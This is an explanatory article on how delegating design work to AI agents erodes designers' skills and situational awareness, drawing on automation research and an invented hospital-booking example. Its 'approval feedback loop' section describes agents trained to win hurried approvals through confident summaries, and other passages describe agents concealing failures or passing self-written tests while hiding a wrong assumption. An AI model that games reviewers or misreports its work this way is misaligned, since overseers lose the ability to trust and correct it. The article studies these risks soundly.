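# Deskilling and Loss of Situational Awareness When Design Work Is Delegated to AI Agents

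## What delegating design work to an AI agent involves

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to plan steps towards a goal it is given, carry them out with tools and return finished work. Interface designers, engineers and software developers now give agents work they used to do themselves, but remain responsible for the results. People who delegate design work may lose the ability to design, or never gain it, a problem usually called deskilling. They may also not know what is in a design they did not make, or where it is heading, when they have to correct it. This second problem is a loss of situational awareness, a term from the study of military pilots.

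A chat assistant only answers requests, and a person applies each answer to the work. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, similarly distinguishes a tool, which helps a person carry out a task, from an agent, which accepts an intent, works through many steps and returns candidate results for review. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, adopt the shorter definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Delegation means giving an agent a piece of work while a person remains accountable for the result. Most of the evidence on agents concerns software, and findings about code may not hold for a screen layout or a steel structure.

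### Design as shared work

Designers frame the problem, which means deciding what the thing is for and what would make it good. They also generate alternatives, choose among them, test the choice and agree changes with colleagues, in no strict order. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration*, describe designers switching between phases and reworking their ideas as they go. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, who write about aerospace engineering, note that designers often lack clarity early on and fully understand the problem only as the solution emerges. If that is right, a team that delegates the attempts at a solution also delegates some of the work that would have helped it understand the problem.

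Design is cooperative mainly because no single person knows enough. Cheng and colleagues point out that it draws on knowledge and skills from many areas, and that designers depend on communication to make decisions and build a shared understanding. One person's choice also changes what the next person can do. As the group works, it develops reasons for its choices. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which proposes a way to record the decisions programmers make with coding agents, builds on a research tradition that treats this reasoning as a "coproduct of design".

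### What design agents can do in late 2026

Figma, a program for drawing interfaces, opened its files to agents in March 2026. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turned 84 public design files into briefs and had eleven models design the 783 screens required, with nobody to answer their questions. Professional designers then compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made which. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, winning 78% of its comparisons, but these were only against other models, not human designers. Across the runs of strong and weak models combined, 68% had inconsistencies in data or interface logic, such as a progress bar that did not match its value, and 54% had overflowing or clipped content.

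Commercial products have moved in the same direction. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Design, which lets users produce prototypes and other visual work through conversation. Claude Design's features now work in every conversation with Claude, including those in the company's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Design* page.

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The agent turned written requirements into a geometry, optimised the shape and then the dimensions against simulated loads, and produced the drawings and a report. After three rounds of questions, the China Classification Society, a certification body, granted approval in principle, which covers only the concept and not the detailed design or fabrication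 still to come. The design needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a baseline that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years, although the agent started from an existing reference model.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues gave an agent a narrower job at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. The agent processed load data for structural analysis, handled changes in units, formats and naming that would have broken a conventional script, and produced correct results in all ten runs. Engineers supervised it and kept the final judgement. The researchers warn that removing mundane tasks can leave engineers with "an exhausting supervisory role".

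*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the context files that software teams write for coding agents, collects earlier findings on agents' work. Teams often merge the changes that agents propose, but people still have to fix them, frequently to meet the project's own standards. In one controlled study, the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points as the task gained structural constraints, such as required layers. Agents are evidently better at writing code that runs than at following a project's structure and standards.

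### One example: a hospital booking service

In an invented example, four people are designing a service that lets patients book, move and cancel hospital appointments on their phones. The team consists of a researcher who has spent weeks in the hospital's booking office, an interaction designer with twelve years' experience, a senior developer, and a junior developer in a first job. They give an agent a one-page brief, the hospital's colours and standard buttons, and access to their design file and code. They ask it for the user flows (the sequences of steps a patient goes through), the screens and the working code.

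The team believes it framed the problem when it wrote the brief, but the brief does not define an appointment. The agent assumes that each appointment is a single slot with a single doctor. In this hospital, many patients need a blood test and then a scan before they see the doctor. The agent's flow looks tidy, and nothing in it alerts the team to the assumption. If the researcher and the designer had drawn the flow themselves, they would have wondered within minutes what an appointment includes and gone back to ask the booking clerks.

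An AI agent can make small design decisions that its user did not request or consider. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), where people designed health displays with generative AI, one participant found that the system had added a "move goal multiplier" while building a different feature. Participants felt in control as long as the AI's choices matched their intentions, but that feeling offers little protection against a mismatch they don't notice. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a tool that lists an agent's decisions for its user. One participant said the list exposed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about."

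The agent is most useful for generating alternatives. Anthropic observed in its launch statement that even experienced designers ration exploration because they rarely have time to prototype a dozen directions. The booking team could ask for a dozen flows, more than it would ever have drawn itself, but it will see only one if it asks just for a finished service. A designer who sketches a calendar view by hand learns that it is mostly empty for a clinic open only on Tuesdays, and remembers this on the next project.

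The agent then chooses how to arrange each screen. Huang and colleagues fixed the content and functions in their briefs and left layout, visual hierarchy and the combination of components to the agent. Given the same brief for a burger-ordering app, one agent set the product image apart and packed the options into compact grids, while another put the image and description in a single card above rows of options. In the booking service, the agent decides how close "cancel" sits to "change", and whether patients first see the earliest slot or the nearest clinic. The team can judge the screen it gets but does not see the arrangements the agent did not choose, and the designer gets no practice in working out what a patient needs first when not everything fits on a phone.

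Design decisions are hardest to see when the agent writes code. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that coding agents choose a framework, a database, a login system and a deployment method together, within seconds and without recording why. They had an agent build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts, and the results ranged from 141 lines in two files to 827 lines in six files with a database. This example is only illustrative, because the longer prompts asked for more and so account for some of the growth. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which the model Sonnet 4.6 received functional requirements but no guidance on structure. In three trials, it built a working system that met every requirement and defaulted to a flat structure that the prompt had never mentioned.

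For the hospital, the equivalent decisions include where patient records are stored, which staff can read them and how to stop two patients from booking the same slot. The team sees a working demonstration. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems built largely by prompting, found that routine coding shrank while people's effort shifted to architecture and auditing, including checking whether the code kept data isolated. Writing the slot-locking code would have taught the junior developer why it is hard to handle two people pressing "book" at the same moment.

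The agent also writes tests, runs them and reports that they pass. It bases the tests on its own reading of the brief, so code built on the single-slot assumption passes them. As *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* notes, passing tests is weak evidence that a change respects a design's constraints. A person who watched a patient's daughter try to book for her mother would learn that the service has no way to act for someone else.

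Finally, colleagues have to agree on changes. Suppose the system holds an appointment slot for ten minutes while a patient fills in the form. In a human team, the senior developer mentions the limit, the designer objects that ten minutes is short for someone reading with a dictionary, and they settle on twenty. An agent can write both the limit and the on-screen warning, so the two match without anyone discussing whether ten minutes is enough. The team gets a list of changed files, unless it has set a checkpoint where the agent stops for approval.

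### Skill and awareness in the example

In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues define deskilling as the degradation of skills a person already had, through reduced practice. For example, an interaction designer who has spent two years approving agents' screens may lay out a form more slowly or less well than before. An older sociological use of the term, which they trace to Harry Braverman, applies to jobs, which employers deskill by breaking work into standard tasks that need less expertise.

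The junior developer never had the skill to lose. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call this never-skilling, a failure to acquire a competency that should have formed. Natali and colleagues use "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing. A researcher needs a measurement of the designer's skill from before the agent arrived to show deskilling, and a comparable junior who learned without an agent to show never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that passes for a real one, as the junior might by copying the agent's flat code structure into everything.

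The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant elements, as when the senior developer notices that the agent has added a table of held slots. The second is comprehension, which here means understanding that a hold stops two patients from booking the same time. The third is prediction, such as foreseeing that abandoned holds will make a clinic look full on the morning it releases a month of appointments. Reading a summary of the agent's changes may get someone only to the first level.

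Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, treat workspace awareness as a kind of situational awareness, specifically an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace. Their framework, intended for groups of two to five people, lists the questions that such a group can normally answer, such as "What goal is that action part of?" and "How did this artifact come to be in this state?"

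People pick up the answers by watching one another work, seeing objects change, and talking. Watching matters a lot. In one study that Gutwin and Greenberg cite, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. The framework covers people, but it is easy to extend to agents. An agent has no hands to watch, its changes to the booking service can arrive hundreds at a time, and it provides a written summary instead of talking. The three colleagues who did not start the agent may not know it is running.

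The level of automation is how much of a task, and which stages, the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level. On the ten-step scale they use, the person does everything at step one, the computer offers a full set of alternatives at step two, and the computer acts without consulting anybody at step ten.

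In the booking project, the agent reads the hospital's old records, works out when patients tend to cancel, picks a flow and builds it. If the team instead asks for three flows and picks one itself, it lowers the level of automation at the deciding stage and leaves the other stages high. Alenezi argues that agents raise automation to a high level at all four stages at once, which places the greatest burden on a supervisor, and that the supervisor also faces what Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. The machine takes the routine work and leaves the person the hard interventions.

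### Aided performance, unaided performance and understanding

Six weeks after launch the hospital asks for a change. Patients who need an interpreter must get double-length appointments.

Aided performance is how quickly and how well the team delivers the work with the agent. Unaided performance is how well the same people would do a comparable job, such as a booking flow for a dental clinic, without the AI. A third measure, understanding of the particular design, is whether anyone on the team can say where the service sets the length of a slot and what else will break if that length doubles.

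Discussions of AI and skill often conflate how well people perform with AI, how well they perform without it, and how well they understand a particular piece of work. A person can have one of these without another. The senior developer may be an excellent programmer who has never read this code. The researcher may know every rule in the service, having checked them all against the clerks' practice, and still be unable to design such a service. Tsim and colleagues cite a second-year medical resident whose AI-written note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it. The resident performed well with AI but understood the note poorly, and the example doesn't show whether the resident could have written a sound note alone.

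People also can't reliably judge their own performance when they use AI tools. In a review of research on novice programmers, Alenezi reports that some used code generators to support their learning, while others grew dependent on them and later did worse unassisted. Struggling novices often finished with an "illusion of competence", believing they had performed better than they had.

Aided performance, unaided performance and understanding each need a separate test. Scoring the finished booking service measures only aided performance. Giving the designer a new problem with the agent switched off measures unaided performance. Questioning the team about this service tests their understanding of it, preferably before faults such as overlapping interpreter appointments appear.

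## Theories of how automation affects skill and awareness

The main theory of why people get worse at work they supervise comes from the study of automation in factories and cockpits. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recounts that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators blamed operator error and called for removing human operators from such systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge replied that automation could make the problems with operators worse instead of ending them. Strauch concluded that more than thirty years after her paper, nobody had solved the problems she raised.

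### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that an engineer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the engineer could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

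Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one output level to another with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may control it like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

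Knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. They gain a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and they had skills that their successors could not be expected to have. In the hospital booking team, the designer with twelve years' experience is like these operators and risks deskilling, while the junior developer is like their successors and risks never-skilling.

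Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what operators keep in mind about the current state of a process, which consists of predictions and decisions they have already made. It takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to act suddenly after hours of automatic control has only minimal information. Similarly, a person who approved the slot hold in the booking service has to work out what its builder already knows, such as why it lasts ten minutes and which screens depend on it.

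Watching the machine is also hard. Psychologists have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

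A company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the machine takes more factors into account than a person can, and works faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Operators also get less practice when the machine works well, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

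Only some of this applies to design agents. Bainbridge was writing about plants and aircraft, where an operator may have minutes or seconds to respond, and accepted that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". A design team usually has time. When the hospital asks for double-length appointments, the senior developer can spend two days reading the code before changing anything. So for most design teams, losing track of a design will delay work by hours or days and will rarely cause an immediate disaster.

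Checking is also easier when the work leaves room for human judgement. A designer can see that "cancel" is too close to "change" without knowing how the agent placed it. The code that stops two patients from booking the same slot is closer to Bainbridge's case, especially if the team gave it to an agent because nobody was sure how to write it. The argument about skill does not depend on time pressure, since skills fade without practice even when nobody is rushed.

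### Why supervision weakens awareness

Bainbridge attributed a supervisor's lack of up-to-date knowledge mainly to the time it takes to build. Mica Endsley has studied why people fail to build this knowledge even when they are watching. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) attributes the failure to poor displays, lapses of vigilance combined with too much trust, and a loss of mental engagement. Showing an agent's changes more clearly might fix the display problem but leave a reviewer just as disengaged.

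*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes three jobs that automation leaves to people. A supervisor observes a computer controller and steps in when it makes a mistake. A monitor has little to do except scan a large number of indicators for one that goes out of range. A passive information processor has to understand what another controller has done and accept or reject it. According to the paper, people do all three jobs badly because scanning and agreeing do not involve them in planning, choosing or carrying out an action.

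Someone who reads an agent's list of changed files and clicks "approve" processes information passively. A developer who writes a patient booking form has to decide what happens when a patient abandons it halfway, but a reviewer can follow every line of the finished code without considering that question.

Automation can also hide a problem by dealing with its symptoms. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 that was flying on autopilot. Kaber and Endsley explain that the autopilot compensated for the failure, so the pilot was unaware of it until the autopilot could no longer cope. The plane then plunged 30,000 feet, according to Sellen and Horvitz's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, which uses the same case to draw lessons for AI. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. The booking agent could similarly hide its mistaken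 assumption that each appointment is a single slot. Whenever a patient needs both a blood test and a scan, it could add a small workaround that passes the software tests, and the team might discover the mistake only after forty workarounds.

Endsley drew the "automation conundrum" from some thirty years of research. As a system gains more automation, and the automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. "More" here covers extra functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks. An agent that returns a finished booking service counts as more automation in all four ways. Chris Wickens's related "lumberjack effect" also covers the benefit of automation, which improves routine performance but can lead to worse outcomes in unusual situations.

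In her 2023 article, Endsley also says that AI is "still not that intelligent", a judgement that has quickly become outdated. The conundrum implies that supervision becomes harder as the machine improves, so it does not depend on that judgement.

People can make up for weak awareness by slowing down and looking more closely, but only if they know it is weak. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's actual awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Those who believed their awareness had improved may have been partly right, because an autopilot gives drivers more time to look around. Endsley thinks awareness becomes more variable, better at some moments and worse at others. If the same is true of design,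 designers who feel they understand an agent's work have little way of knowing whether their awareness is better or worse at that moment.

People learn from experience where a system tends to fail, but Endsley points out that this knowledge can go out of date without their noticing when the system changes. A designer who learned that last spring's agent left out error messages may keep checking for missing ones after the company has replaced it with a model that has other weaknesses.

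Kaber and Endsley divide control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and define ten levels of automation by who does each task. In batch processing, the person generates and selects the options and the computer implements them. In supervisory control, the computer generates, selects and implements the options, and the person only shares in the monitoring. If the booking team draws several flows, picks one and has the agent code it, this is something like batch processing. Asking for a finished service is closer to supervisory control. The theory implies that the team will understand its design better if it draws the flows, though Kaber and Endsley do not conclude that people should do everything themselves. Simulator experiments have tested similar predictions in other kinds of work.

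### The substitution myth

Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a human function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. For example, a manager who has an agent draw user flows may expect everything else in the project to stay the same. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025), a study of how interface designers discuss AI, connects this belief with the Fitts list, an early attempt to divide tasks between humans and machines according to which does each better.

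The list treats the abilities of both sides as fixed, but automation changes what people are good at. The list also depends on how tasks are divided, which is often arbitrary. "Draw the user flow" looks like a single task, but a designer who does it by hand also phones the booking clerks with questions, and nobody makes those calls when an agent takes over the drawing.

Delegation also creates work, because someone has to write the brief and check the result. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. A designer quoted by Shukla and colleagues similarly complained that if an AI tool's output needs verifying, the time-saving argument "goes out the window".

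The substitution myth can also mislead people who predict decline. If delegation changes the rest of the job, designers may need new skills, and a forecast that counts only the skills they lose will be too pessimistic.

### Awareness in teams

Bainbridge and Endsley mostly describe one person working with one machine. Bainbridge did note that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a team with no clear division of responsibility. Research on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together through shared systems, gives a fuller account of what a team might lose.

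*Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how scientists and AI agents work together, takes several concepts from this research. Articulation work is the often invisible work of assigning, ordering, combining and repairing tasks that depend on each other. Common ground is a shared understanding of the goals, assumptions and state of the task. Workspace awareness, for which the survey draws on Dourish and Bellotti (1992) and Gutwin and Greenberg, lets colleagues adjust their actions to one another's.

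Together, these concepts suggest that colleagues learn the state of a design partly by coordinating their work on it. When the designer and the senior developer argue about who should change the booking form first, each finds out what the other is planning. An agent that assigns the work, sets its order and resolves the conflicts may give the team a consistent design, but it also removes occasions for people to learn what is in it. This inference comes from research on human teams and still needs testing on teams that use agents. Liang and colleagues identify a related risk in science, where a system can produce an apparently correct result but lose track of disagreements, sources and who was accountable.

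How much skill and awareness a team loses should depend on what it delegates. Palanque (2025), in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, separates group work into production, coordination and communication. When people write a document together, they produce by typing the text, coordinate by settling who edits it and when, and communicate by talking about it. If the booking team uses agents only for production, such as drafting screens, its members have to fit the pieces together themselves.

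Suppose they let an agent do the fitting too. The designer adds the doctor's name to the confirmation page. On the same day, the senior developer removes the name from the data sent to the page, because clinics often swap doctors at short notice. Without an agent, the page breaks and the two of them spend ten minutes finding out why. An agent can reconcile the changes in seconds by fetching the name from somewhere else. The page then works, but patients see the wrong doctor's name, and the designer never learns that clinics swap doctors.

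Agents are also harder to predict than colleagues. Palanque points out that people predict what others will do by guessing what they are thinking. A pedestrian can see that a driver is looking away from the road, but a driverless car gives no such sign unless its designers add one. Palanque therefore argues that partly autonomous systems need to share more information about their state and behaviour.

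However, cooperative-work research does not imply that all coordination is worth keeping. Schmidt and Simone (1996) studied coordination mechanisms, which are agreed procedures and the documents that support them, such as a standard bug report form. Long before AI agents existed, teams adopted these mechanisms to spend less time on articulation work. Few people would say that a shared calendar has damaged their understanding of a project. Automating coordination probably affects understanding most when it replaces a discussion that would have exposed a disagreement or a false assumption, and hardly at all when the discussion would only have settled whose turn it was.

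### Why the losses may be smaller

Many of the designers whose articles Shukla and colleagues analysed expect AI to take over repetitive tasks and leave them more time for strategy and creative work. On this view, skills are moving to a higher level of abstraction. Programming is a good precedent. Programmers once wrote instructions for particular processors by hand, but compilers now translate more readable code into those instructions. Most programmers today could not write the instructions themselves, yet they build far larger systems than their predecessors did.

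An AI agent is less like a compiler than it seems, because a compiler follows fixed rules. The programmer's code determines what the program does, so the programmer seldom needs to inspect the compiler's output. A one-page brief does not fully specify a booking service, so the agent had to decide what an appointment was, and it decided wrongly. People can safely work at the higher level if they specify everything that matters, or if lower-level mistakes become visible at the level where they work.

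It also matters whether the higher skill depends on the lower one, which theory cannot settle. Bainbridge's account of knowledge suggests that people learn to judge flows by drawing them and seeing how they turn out. If so, a junior who never draws one will judge them badly. But a junior who compares a hundred agent-made flows with what patients actually did might learn to judge them well, and perhaps faster.

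Another argument is that cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do some of one's mental work, frees attention for more valuable work. Bainbridge herself reported some evidence for this from a study of pilots. When the environment was abnormal, pilots on autopilot planned in less depth, apparently because the autopilot was handling the conditions. During aircraft emergencies they planned more, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. The benefit of offloading therefore depends largely on how people use the freed attention. If the booking team's designer spends the hours saved sitting with patients in the waiting room, the team may understand the service better than if the designer had drawn every screen. But the designer may instead spend those hours supervising a second agent.

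Finally, some skills stop being needed. Sellen and Horvitz accept that a shallow understanding of a subject may not matter for some tasks, and ask which skills will wither and which new ones people will need. They also think automation without detailed oversight may suit low-stakes work where people understand the AI's behaviour well. A designer who can no longer cut out a photograph by hand has lost little, because the result is easy to judge by eye and another tool can redo it. Losing the ability to work out what happens when two patients book at once would be riskier, because someone on the team needs that ability to recognise a bad solution.

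People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reply in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder this time, but they do not show that it will fail.

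They also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current regulations still require oversight. Another, simpler reason to keep people involved in design is that even an agent whose goals match the hospital's exactly won't have information about the blood tests unless someone provides it.

### The approval feedback loop

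Mitchell and colleagues propose that poor supervision might change AI agents themselves, which it did not do to the machines in Bainbridge's plants. For example, the senior developer might approve one of the booking agent's plans at the end of a long day because its summary reads well. The company that makes the agent counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version. Training then favours whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans simple enough to skim. Reviewers approve these even more readily, and the company trains on those approvals too.

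This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company measures approval but wants correct work that someone has examined carefully. AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Here the weak point in the measure would be the person giving the approval.

The loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues label it "potential" and support it with evidence about its parts. They cite studies in which users preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them, took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, or dealt with agents that concealed their failures. None of these studies shows the whole cycle. Researchers could test it directly by training one agent on hurried approvals and another on careful ones, then checking whether reviewers miss more errors in the first agent's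 plans.

The loop also requires careless approvals to have a substantial effect on training. Models that write code can also learn from test results, which do not depend on how tired the reviewer is, although passing tests is weak evidence of good design. A screen layout has no comparable test, so the hypothesis is more plausible for interface design than for code. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers are moving from human feedback towards AI-generated feedback, which they count as a further loss of human correction. However, this shift should also weaken the loop, since a tired reviewer's approvals would then have less influence on the next model.

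### When a better agent outweighs weaker review

Most of these theories are about how well people can check and correct a machine. The harm that reaches users also depends on how often the machine is wrong. The following calculation is illustrative, and its figures are invented. An agent makes 100 design decisions, some of them are errors, and reviewers catch a certain share of those:

missed errors = errors × (1 − detection rate)

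| Situation | Errors in 100 decisions | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, attentive reviewers | 8 | 70% | 2.4 |
| Better agent, less attentive reviewers | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| Much better agent, less attentive reviewers | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |

If the reviewers' detection rate falls from 70% to 30%, halving the agent's errors from 8 to 4 leaves patients slightly worse off, but cutting them to 2 leaves patients better off. The break-even point is about 3.4 errors, so the agent has to make at least 57% fewer errors to compensate for the decline in checking.

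If an agent is reliable enough, fewer errors get through than before, however badly people review its work. If it makes 2 errors, at most 2 can get through, which is fewer than the original 2.4. Anyone who expects agents to be that reliable soon has a fair reply to Bainbridge, at least on the number of errors.

But the two figures in the formula are probably not independent. Endsley's conundrum implies that detection falls because the agent has improved, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. The formula also weights all errors equally, so a misaligned label counts as much as two patients booked into one slot, and it leaves out the work after delivery, when someone has to find and fix the missed errors that patients run into. A team that no longer designs may take longer to fix one or two errors than it used to take to fix three.

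## Simulator experiments on people supervising automation

Researchers usually study how people supervise automation in simulators, where it can fail without hurting anyone. Participants fly an aircraft, plot a route or run a power station with varying amounts of help from automation. Then the help stops or something goes wrong, and the researchers record how well people cope. None of these tasks is design work, but researchers can use them to measure aided performance, unaided performance and understanding separately.

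### How researchers measure awareness

One common test of situational awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens so that participants cannot look anything up, and asks questions. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude, say whether it is high enough to clear the hills ahead, and predict where it will be in five minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records, so the results do not depend on how well informed participants feel.

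People who remember little but know where to look score badly on the test. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on and times the answers. If the senior developer has forgotten how long the booking service holds a slot but can find the line of code in ten seconds, they would fail the first test and do well on the second. The second test is closer to the daily work of design teams, who nearly always have their files open. But the first probably better predicts whether someone will notice a problem unprompted, because people rarely look up a setting they have no reason to suspect.

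Researchers also infer awareness from mistakes, such as when an operator follows bad advice from the machine or misses a fault that triggered no alarm. This is convenient but can become circular. If researchers count a missed fault as evidence of low awareness, they cannot then use low awareness to explain why the operator missed it.

The booking team could try a freeze test on its own service. One member would close the files and ask the others how long a slot hold lasts, what it prevents and how abandoned holds will affect the calendar. The team can check the first answer against the code. A flight simulator can calculate where an aircraft will be, but nobody has a simulator that predicts what the hospital's patients will do, so the last answer is harder to check.

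### Recovery after automation fails

In the best-known experiment on awareness and recovery, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control the human operator kept, and the expert system later failed. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) reports that low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness fell under automation most likely because people had shifted from actively to passively processing information.

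Endsley and Kiris's results favoured intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved in some of the decisions. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored the same idea with a task that required people to control a constantly changing situation. In this task, however, awareness tended to be better with more automation, recovery hardly varied, and participants found the more automated versions more demanding.

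In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to find out whether there was a general pattern. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that the meta-analysis was a test of the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps routine work but makes failures worse. Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, by amount of automation and by result, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

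| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, and all but the one for workload are statistically significant. Results vary considerably between experiments. Recovery was worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that tested it, almost the same in three and better in one. Awareness was worse with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and was better in two. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is one of the clearest cases of the trade-off, with a tau of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness.

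Tau measures how consistently results change with automation, not by how much, so a team cannot tell from these figures whether it would take 5% longer to recover or five times as long. The meta-analysis also treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect in a small experiment could count as no effect. It also counted some operators' mistakes as signs of low awareness, which makes the awareness result a little circular.

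The most useful finding for design comes from six experiments that compared automation that helped people understand a situation with automation that also chose what to do about it. Across these experiments, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery from a breakdown. The recovery result is promising but needs more testing, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery and the same three researchers ran both.

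A plausible explanation is the generation effect, people's tendency to remember things better when they have produced them themselves. If the booking agent only works out when patients tend to cancel, the team still has to decide what to do about it and will probably remember the decision and the reasons, whereas the team makes no such decision if the agent also picks the flow.

The meta-analysis gave less support to the idea of a safe middle level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, even at low levels. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, similarly concluded that people were more aware at intermediate levels than under full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

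### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, think such experiments are a poor guide to professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they reexamined the four experiments with other participants, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found little sign of the trade-off. But these experiments were mostly small. One had six participants and another had three in each condition, so the lack of significant effects is weak evidence that there were no effects.

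Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed procedures using a computerised system that guided them through the steps. In one condition they did everything themselves, and in three others the system did progressively more.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small valves. One of these failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open. Later the plant developed a fault, such as a leak, and the reactor shut down automatically. The stuck valve now let coolant escape, and the crew had to close another valve quickly to block the flow.

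More automation did not make the crews worse at this or change their workload, and their awareness scores went up. The meta-analysis would predict the opposite, and the participants were the kind of people that most earlier experiments had left out.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. Their main objection is that the prediction concerns automation that stops working or gives bad advice, whereas in the experiment a valve stuck and the procedure system kept working. A good system for handling faults should help people handle them, so it would not be surprising if more automation of this kind did no harm.

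They also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. But an operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had only eight crews, and it did not measure routine performance, so it could show at most one side of a trade-off.

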